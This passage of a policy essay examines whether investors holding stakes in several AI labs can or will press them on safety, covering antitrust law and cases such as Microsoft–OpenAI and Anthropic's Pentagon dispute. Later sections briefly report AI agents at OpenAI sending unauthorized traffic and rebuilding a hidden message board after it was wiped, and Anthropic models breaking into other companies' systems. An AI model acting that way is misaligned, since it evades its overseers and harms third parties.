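|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal coal | +25.5% | −19.2% | – |
| South Powder River Basin coal | +21.2% | −18.2% | +6.1% |

The private producers' increase supports the states' case, because it suggests that companies without these shareholders saw a reason to dig more. The increase would also have offset part of any climate benefit.

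The managers say they are passive investors and that each decided for itself to join climate groups. They also say the comparison should begin in 2020, when the pandemic had already cut demand. Output rose from that year. BlackRock also says that coal production fell because power plants have been buying less coal for years, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

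The FTC and the Justice Department sided with the states in May 2025. In their view, a stake only has to be large enough to influence a company in a way that harms competition. They accept that fund managers may talk to directors about good governance and oversight, but object when an owner of competing companies discourages those companies from competing and customers suffer.

In August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let almost the whole case go ahead. He had to assume that the states' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the managers had done anything wrong. He made several points that matter for other common owners:

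- Owning shares in competitors is not what the states object to. The alleged offense is using the shares to reduce competition.
- The Clayton Act protects people who buy stock "solely for investment", but they lose this protection if they use the stock to reduce competition, "by voting or otherwise".
- The managers' public climate commitments, their votes against directors and their meetings with the companies could together show such use.
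- A moral motive is no excuse. The judge in fact treated the managers' shared concern about the climate as one sign that they might have acted together, though he called that part of the case "a close call".

Opponents of climate action have drawn "specious" legal theories from the ruling, according to a post on a Columbia Law School blog. The court decided only whether the states' allegations were plausible.

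Vanguard settled in February 2026, denying that it broke the law but agreeing to pay $29.5 million and follow a set of "passivity commitments" for five years. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, Vanguard will not join groups that call for output or emissions targets, threaten to sell shares to get its way, or urge any company to reduce carbon emissions. It also agreed not to nominate directors or propose shareholder resolutions, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026).

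BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the coal suit brought by state attorneys general. In March 2026 they asked the judge to dismiss claims based on what people had paid for electricity, arguing that too many other markets lie between a coal mine and a household bill. Jarvis (2026) reports in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed* that the judge narrowed the case around the start of November but let Iowa and Nebraska continue to pursue claims for their residents.

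The case may end for political reasons before it reaches trial. In November, Democrats won the attorney general's office in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, all of which are plaintiffs. Iowa is also one of the two states whose electricity claims survived. Koenig (2026), in *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case*, reports that observers think these results could doom the suit.

### Whether the same reasoning would reach AI investors

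Suppose an investor with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI asked all three to release models more slowly. On Judge Kernodle's reading of the Clayton Act, it could break the law without controlling any of them. It might not even need votes, since the Act covers using stock "by voting or otherwise". The investor would be safest doing nothing, and its claim to be passive would weaken the more its pressure worked.

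A cloud company that withheld chips would be using its power as a supplier, not its shares, so the Clayton Act's rule on stock might not apply. The Sherman Act would apply if the labs or other suppliers had agreed to the plan.

The investor could hardly defend a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering could lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that Congress had decided in favor of competition, and that a defendant can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition is harmful.

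Acting alone would not necessarily protect the investor from the Sherman Act either. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States*, a 1939 case that Judge Kernodle cites, a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked each to impose conditions on rival cinemas. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court held that they had conspired, though nobody proved that they had discussed it with one another.

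In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an investor could stop a race by convincing each lab that the other would hold back. If the investor did this in a letter addressed to both labs, it would look a lot like the letter the cinema chain sent.

AI investors would have some defenses that the coal investors lack. The states say a coal company can't cut its emissions without digging less coal, but a lab can improve its security and still release its models on time. Anyone who sued over slower progress might also struggle to claim damages. In September 2026 a federal court dismissed Michigan's suit accusing oil companies of holding back clean energy. It ruled that less innovation was not an antitrust injury without higher prices or lower output, according to Mondaq's *Michigan's Novel Antitrust Climate Suit Against Energy Companies Dismissed*. A lab's customers could still argue that fewer models meant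 less output.

Shared safety standards are easier to defend than limits on the pace of AI development. Judge Kernodle contrasted the climate groups with the trade association in *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute*, a 1988 case. The association let manufacturers put its logo on equipment that met its quality standards, but equipment without the logo could still be bought and sold. In his view, the climate groups asked members for commitments and threatened a whole industry, not only products that failed a standard.

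*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways labs could cooperate, from joint testing and incident reports to an agreement to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The next table applies the coal ruling and the older cases to four requests an investor might make of every lab. The rankings are a judgment, since no court has ruled on any of these requests.

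| Request to every lab | Closest comparison | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Explain who oversees safety and publish test results | the governance talks that the FTC and Justice Department accept | low |
| Seek a safety certificate that customers are free to ignore | the equipment logo | low |
| Hold back any model that fails an agreed test | a quality standard, but one that can reduce output | uncertain |
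| Train or release models more slowly | the alleged coal cuts | high |

Even the first request could cause trouble if it asked for too much. The states separately accuse the coal investors of pressing companies to disclose their future output, which could help competitors coordinate. An investor that asked every lab for its release dates or computing plans could face a similar accusation. The risk of the third request would depend largely on whether the test measured a real danger and whether an outsider had set it.

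Anthropic asked in 2024 for official guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead argues that even unfounded fear of a lawsuit can deter labs from cooperating, and proposes exemptions modeled on existing ones for joint research.

Investors can avoid most of these problems by asking the government for a rule. US antitrust law generally protects people who jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition. An investor that would risk a lawsuit by asking three labs to accept a limit could therefore ask Congress to impose the same limit on all of them.

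### Rules that reward passive investors

Other rules make it harder for an investor to press a company than to stay quiet, even when nobody has harmed competition. An investor must notify the government before a large purchase of voting shares and then wait, usually for 30 days. An investor that buys up to 10% "solely for the purpose of investment" is exempt, provided it does not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions.

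The duty to notify depends on the value of the shares, so it can apply to venture funds with 1% of a lab, even though they may think of it as a rule for bigger investors. The threshold is a little over $130 million, and 1% of Anthropic was worth almost $10 billion in May 2026. A fund that planned to press for a delayed release might have to notify the government before buying voting shares. The fee for a very large purchase can exceed $2 million, which such a fund could easily afford, but the lab and the regulators would learn from the filing that the fund meant to interfere.

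The Justice Department enforced this rule against ValueAct, an activist fund that bought more than $2.5 billion of shares in the rival oil service companies Halliburton and Baker Hughes while they were trying to merge. ValueAct claimed to be a passive investor, but the department said it had planned to influence both companies. ValueAct paid $11 million in 2016 to settle the case.

Companies that compete with a lab can't rely on the exemption, because the FTC has long considered competing with a company inconsistent with investing in it passively. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already had a reason to accept non-voting shares, and this strengthens it.

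Securities law has a similar effect on investors that own more than 5% of a listed company's voting stock. A passive holder may file a short form, Schedule 13G. A holder seeking to influence control must file the longer Schedule 13D, disclose its plans and update them quickly. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission said that an investor could lose the right to the short form by pressing managers for a specific change, for example by making its votes for directors conditional on that change. The investor may still explain its views and how they affect its votes. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting with companies while they worked out what the guidance meant.

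The SEC's guidance has little effect at the labs for now. OpenAI isn't listed, and Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares have no votes, so they don't count toward the 5% threshold. The guidance would matter more if index funds eventually owned as large a share of Anthropic as they do of other large companies.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act affects multi-lab investors more directly. It forbids one person to serve on the boards of two competing companies, unless the business in which they compete is small. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, left Apple's board in 2009 while the FTC was investigating the two companies' shared directors. Regulators also apply the ban to a firm that has different people represent it on competing companies' boards.

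An investor with a director at one lab could therefore be unable to appoint one at another. If a fund that already had a board seat at Anthropic bought 10% of OpenAI, it would have to influence OpenAI through meetings or its power to withhold money. An investor that wants a say in safety decisions wouldn't face this restriction if its second investment were in an airline rather than a rival lab.

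### What carries over to AI labs

The climate campaigns suggest that common owners would find it much easier to get AI labs to publish safety policies and test results than to delay releases. Disclosure costs a company little, and most of its shareholders can agree on it. A release that brings in billions of dollars is more like BP's oil production, and if a lab gave one up, an investor like Elliott might soon press it to reverse the decision. Anthropic's founders could ignore such an investor, but they could just as easily ignore common owners who asked for caution.

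The drug startups suggest that common owners might also affect safety by cutting off funding to the lab that has fallen behind. In Gan's model, if two labs raced instead of three and nothing else changed, the hurdle for another month of delay would fall from 8.3% to about 4.3%, so both labs would go more slowly. But the effect on drug startups was limited to markets with few competitors and investors with larger stakes. A fund with 1% of a lab could not cut off its funding. Losing a lab would also leave its customers with one fewer company to choose from.

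None of these industries had investors like Amazon and Google, which sell computing power to the AI labs they invest in and also compete with them. BlackRock doesn't sell fuel to airlines or machinery to coal companies, and it doesn't run an airline. The disputes over airline fares and coal are about whether shareholder votes and meetings with management changed anything, so they provide little evidence of what Amazon or Google could achieve by withholding computing power.

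BlackRock and Vanguard have more reason than venture funds to fear an AI accident that damages the whole economy, but the law and politics have made them less willing to act on that fear. Vanguard's settlement requires it to seek the best long-term returns for each of its US funds. A fund that owned the whole stock market might well earn more if Anthropic delayed a dangerous model. Vanguard could consider that when it voted. But it has promised not to use its shares to direct a company's business strategy, and asking for the delay would probably break that promise.

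## What investors in AI labs have done about safety

Vanguard's promise doesn't bind Amazon, Microsoft or the venture funds that back AI labs. Since 2019, several of these investors have had chances to press a lab about safety, and court filings, company statements and news reports describe some of what they did. But investors make many of their requests in private, so they may have pressed labs in ways these sources don't mention.

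### Microsoft when OpenAI was its only large stake

If backing several labs makes an investor care less about safety at each, we would expect Microsoft to have pressed OpenAI hardest on safety before 2024. Microsoft had no stake in Mistral or Anthropic then, and its new AI products depended on OpenAI's models.

Microsoft helped set up the Deployment Safety Board, a safety check it shared with OpenAI. According to Microsoft, the two companies established the board's review process in 2021, before any law required it, and used it on models including GPT-4. The reviews included assessing what a model could do.

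The joint board doesn't seem to have approved everything it saw. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. It may have rejected the other two or not finished reviewing them.

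Hagey and, in April 2026, The New Yorker reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. According to The New Yorker's account, as relayed in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft ran the test through its Bing search engine in 2022 after OpenAI had advised against it. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes separate signs of a Bing chatbot running there in late 2022. Those signs support the claim that a test took place, but not that Microsoft lacked approval.

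If these accounts are right, Microsoft was less careful than the lab it had invested in. Its stake in the lab probably had little to do with this. Microsoft was preparing to add a chatbot to Bing, which competed with Google, and wanted to launch quickly.

Microsoft's lack of a stake in a second lab may explain an earlier episode better. The "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter said that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI safely. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made this clause his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft had gained a veto over any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's article.

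An investor with a stake only in OpenAI could lose most of its money if OpenAI gave its resources to a rival, while one with equal stakes in both would lose much less and so have less need of a veto. The veto therefore fits the racing models' prediction that a single-lab investor will resist restraint. But investors often ask for a veto over mergers, and Microsoft might have wanted one even if it had owned part of every lab.

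### Microsoft and Altman's return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Directors had come to distrust him partly because of his account of the joint safety board's approvals. They also learned that he hadn't told them about the test in India.

Microsoft had no vote to reverse Altman's firing. Instead, it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. OpenAI reinstated Altman within days, after what IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* describes as a staff revolt and pressure from powerful backers, including Microsoft. Toner was among the directors who left.

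Microsoft had unusually strong leverage. In the earlier formula, L was close to the whole value of OpenAI, because a lab without researchers is worth little. The job offer was public, so the board had good reason to think Microsoft meant it. Microsoft used this leverage to bring back Altman as chief executive, and it is not known to have asked for any safety measure in return. Outside investigators later examined the allegations against him but produced no written report, according to Tech Brew.

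If Microsoft had also held large stakes in other labs, it might have acted differently. It would have lost less if OpenAI had collapsed, and it could have let the board's decision stand. It might also have paid less attention to who ran OpenAI. Having all its money in one lab gave Microsoft a strong reason to keep that lab running, but that alone didn't give it a reason to make the lab careful.

After 2023, Microsoft invested in Mistral and Anthropic and published more safety rules for its own models. The terms OpenAI announced in October 2025 for its partnership with Microsoft don't mention the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft may look more cautious in public than it did in 2022, but so do most large AI developers. Nothing in this comparison suggests that Microsoft pressed OpenAI harder on safety before it invested in other labs.

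Comparing one company's behavior in two periods is a weak test, because much else changed between them. A better test would compare investors with different stakes facing the same event, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon nearly allows this.

### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was reportedly worth about $200 million, or about 1% of its annual revenue. The larger danger for its investors was the government's response when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, threatened to designate the company a "supply-chain risk" and said that all government contractors would then have to stop using Anthropic's technology anywhere in their business. Anthropic disputed his authority to order this. About 80% of its revenue came from business customers, many of which might have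 left to avoid trouble with the government.

Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) gives the fullest account of what investors did, citing seven people who knew of the talks. Amodei discussed the dispute with major investors, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration.

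The investors told Anthropic that they still supported it, but they wanted a settlement. Some blamed Amodei for antagonizing officials, and a person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others thought he could no longer back down without alienating employees and customers who admired his position. The talks were about avoiding a ban on Anthropic's products. Reuters doesn't report any investor asking Anthropic to drop its limits or offering anything to help it keep them.

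Few of Anthropic's investors defended it publicly in its dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to two people briefed on the meeting. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might make the administration angrier. Another said Anthropic had asked it to stay quiet, so some investors may have kept silent to help the company.

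Smaller investors were freer to disagree. Mathews (2026) interviewed six of Anthropic's investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its limits but said that America's adversaries were developing the same capabilities under far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic overall, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if the dispute didn't help. Mathews points out that the largest investors matter more than the roughly 270 others.

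The day after Anthropic sued the government on March 9, Microsoft (2026) submitted a brief supporting Anthropic and asking the judge to suspend the designation for existing contracts. Microsoft argued mostly about the cost to contractors. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Anthropic's products but had given its suppliers no time. Microsoft had built those products into some of what it sold to the military, and would have had to find and replace them.

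Microsoft also took a position on the limits themselves, writing that AI should not carry out mass surveillance at home or "put the country in a position where autonomous machines could independently start a war". The second limit is narrower than Anthropic's because it might allow a weapon to choose its own targets in a war that people had already started, which Anthropic's rule would forbid.

Amazon and Microsoft acted quite differently from how hedged investors would be expected to act. The table shows how the value of each investor's shares would have changed, in billions of dollars, if the designation had cut Anthropic's $380 billion valuation by 10%, or $38 billion, and OpenAI had gained 60% of that amount. It uses the estimated stakes from March 2026 for Microsoft and Nvidia. For Amazon, it uses the company's November stake in Anthropic and the roughly 1.8% of OpenAI that Amazon's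 first $15 billion would have bought.

| Investor | Anthropic shares | OpenAI shares | Total | What it reportedly did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −5.5 | +0.4 | −5.1 | Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side |
| Nvidia | −1.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 | belonged to a trade group that wrote to the Pentagon |
| Microsoft | −0.5 | +5.2 | +4.7 | backed Anthropic in court |

Based on their shareholdings alone, Microsoft stood to gain from Anthropic's trouble and Amazon stood to lose, yet Microsoft supported Anthropic more openly. Amazon did belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that also included Nvidia and whose letter expressed concern about the designation without naming Anthropic. The size of each company's stakes is a poor guide to how it behaved, and its dealings with the government probably mattered more. Microsoft would have had to rebuild products, while Amazon,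 a large government supplier itself, may have thought it had more to lose from a public argument.

People without stakes to protect were often bolder than investors. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed their own brief supporting Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that groups of workers at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft used the dispute to press their employers to disclose more about the services they sell to government agencies. OpenAI, which had taken over the Pentagon work, also said it was working to get the designation removed.

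The investors didn't get the settlement they wanted. The Pentagon went ahead with the designation, and the two sides were still in court in July, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026).

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic gave up one of its main safety promises on February 24, 2026, a few days before the Pentagon dropped the company. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version, which replaced the policy that day, does not include this commitment.

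An Anthropic executive defended easing the company's AI safety restrictions by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Investors with stakes in several labs should have been the most likely to object to the new policy. If the extension of Gan's model is right, an investor with similar stakes in Anthropic and each of its rivals had a reason to oppose the policy, while one with a stake only in Anthropic had a reason to welcome it.

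No investor is known to have objected, regardless of which labs it held stakes in. This is weak evidence, because an investor could have complained in private, and the Pentagon dispute soon dominated the news. Investors may also have thought the risk was much lower than Gan assumes, which would leave them little to gain from one lab's restraint. Few funds hold equal stakes in all the leading labs. But if investors with stakes in rival labs have a special interest in restraint, this was an obvious time to say so, because Anthropic had just raised $30 billion.

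### What Amazon told the government about Fable 5

Amazon's warning to the White House in June about the flaw in Fable 5 is the clearest public example of an investor's complaint leading to restrictions on a lab.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), when Jassy mentioned the flaw on June 11, White House officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's most advanced models. Nolan's account of the call comes partly from people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted to make Amazon look responsible.

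At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the afternoon of June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then imposed its restrictions. Neither account reports that Jassy asked for this.

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by then and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It could have tried to make some of the planned investment conditional on a fix, but it is not known to have done so. The threat might not have worked, since Anthropic had plenty of cash. The government, however, could take away the whole product. Amazon, which had no votes, thus found a more powerful way to influence Anthropic than its shares gave it, although it may not have intended the result.

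Hedging is an unlikely motive, because Amazon stood to lose far more on its Anthropic shares than it could gain from OpenAI. If Jassy did complain about every lab's models, he was also drawing attention to OpenAI's.

People disagree about whether the shutdown made anyone safer. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what people defending their own systems would normally ask. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, said the report showed that Fable 5 could find flaws in at least four programs, but he considered this far from dangerous. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the release seriously enough. The two sides settled the matter at the end of June.

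### Investors after the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI's investors an obvious reason to ask about safety. According to a panel of scientists that the United Nations set up to study AI, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized network traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but they built another within days of the tests restarting.

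The Financial Times reported on August 1 that Amazon's last payment for its OpenAI shares had arrived that week, according to 张. The payment came within weeks of a serious accident at OpenAI. That same week, on July 30, Anthropic, in which Amazon had also invested, disclosed similar accidents in which its own models had broken into other companies' systems.

The timing does not show what Amazon asked OpenAI in private. Amazon may have sought assurances before it paid, or it may have settled on the payment date months earlier, after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft. But if the Financial Times is right that OpenAI had met neither of the agreed conditions, Amazon could have waited for an explanation of the attack, so it either chose not to wait or quickly got an explanation that satisfied it.

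Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock in November, after Anthropic had found a fourth break-in by its models. They could have asked for stricter testing in return, but nothing public shows whether they did. Losing their investment would have had little effect on Anthropic, which already had five times that much in cash.

At the offer price, Amazon and Google had gained roughly $260 billion on the $51 billion they had invested in Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg. Any loss in the value of their stakes from Anthropic's accidents was small compared with that gain, so an investor that watched only the share price would have concluded that the lab's safety record was good enough.

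Nvidia responded more openly than most. After the attack, it formed an AI security alliance that left out OpenAI, even though Nvidia owned part of the company. This at least acknowledged the problem, but an alliance has little influence over a lab that isn't a member. When lab leaders later called for slower progress, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, arguing that companies should get the engineering right and let independent evaluators question them, as auditors do with their accounts. One would expect this position from a company that sells chips to every lab, since a slowdown could cost it a great deal and evaluators cost it almost nothing.

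### Where the commitments of 2026 came from

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its most powerful models more slowly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit outside evaluators came from this essay and Altman's reply. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the direction but said the details needed work.

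Employees had been pressing for changes too. Days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's models for hidden bad behavior, stayed at the company but estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more intelligent than people.

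In their account of these events, Rosenbacke and colleagues do not mention any investor that helped bring about the promises. Google is a partial exception, because it owns part of Anthropic and employs Hassabis. But he spoke as the head of a rival lab, and he would have had the same reasons to comment if Google had never bought shares in Anthropic. Investors may have encouraged the promises privately, and Anthropic probably told at least one of its largest backers about a plan that might slow its growth.

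Anthropic's prospectus a few weeks later suggests that the company didn't expect prospective shareholders to want much more. On Mowshowitz's reading, it plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. It also warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Prospectuses are an imperfect guide to what shareholders want, because lawyers write them largely to protect companies from lawsuits. Still, if Anthropic had thought investors would pay extra for caution, it would have had good reason to advertise its own.

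The promises are modest, since neither lab has said an outsider can stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the plan with bank supervision, which works because a bank can't stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, and a supervisor who gets no answer can issue a formal warning and then an order. No investor has publicly offered to provide the equivalent of that order by making new funding depend on an evaluator's verdict.

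### Asking investors who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors to answer for their own part in this. In October 2026, they proposed that everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI should publicly answer three questions:

- Who inside the organization can stop a system, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
- Who outside the organization checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
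- What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

A venture fund has no model to switch off, so it would have to adapt the questions. It could name the partner who can refuse a lab more money on safety grounds, and say how often that partner has done so. Amazon could say who decides whether a model is safe enough to sell on its cloud, and whether that person has ever held one back. "Never" would be an acceptable answer, because by the paper's standard an honest statement that nobody has used a power is better than a description of how it would work in theory.

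The paper also proposes that asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds put the questions to the labs and AI-using companies they own shares in. The funds would publish a list of which labs and companies have answered and consider it when they vote. The proposal suits large diversified funds best, since they also own shares in the banks, hospitals and factories that rely on the labs' models.

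Publishing a question would be cheap enough to overcome much of the free-rider problem. In the earlier example, a safety measure would add $5 billion to the value of a lab, and an investor owns 1.5% of that lab. Suppose that publishing a question costs the investor $100,000 and raises the chance that the lab acts by only half a percentage point. The investor would gain 0.005 × 0.015 × $5 billion, or $375,000, on average. Pressing the lab hard in private wasn't worth the $20 million it would have cost the same investor. The legal risk of publishing the question would also be low, as it is for other questions about oversight.

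Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that trustees who ignore a risk that others have named publicly may have to answer for it later. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a trustee can know about a risk and reasonably decide that the expected return justifies it. The large gains on AI shares so far would make that easy to argue. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they might benefit if many organizations adopted the idea.

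They don't expect publication to be enough, because they predict that every lab will express support and that much of what the labs publish will be impossible to check. They propose that funds, insurers and cloud companies later provide money, insurance and computing only to labs that accept independent supervision. A rule that let supervisors stop a lab would take effect only once an agreed number of labs had signed up, so that the first to sign wouldn't fall behind the others.

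Shareholders of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft can press the companies by putting proposals to a vote at annual meetings. They have filed proposals about AI at all three, on subjects such as misinformation. They could also file proposals about the companies' investments in AI labs, for example asking Amazon to disclose any safety conditions in its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such votes are usually only advisory, but they might lead the companies to answer questions about terms they have so far blacked out.

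Such a proposal can get a low vote despite considerable support from outside shareholders. Alphabet's founders control about half of its votes, so if they opposed a proposal that got 20% of all votes, about 40% of the other votes would have supported it. No founder has that much control at Amazon or Microsoft, so the result there would depend more on the big index fund managers.
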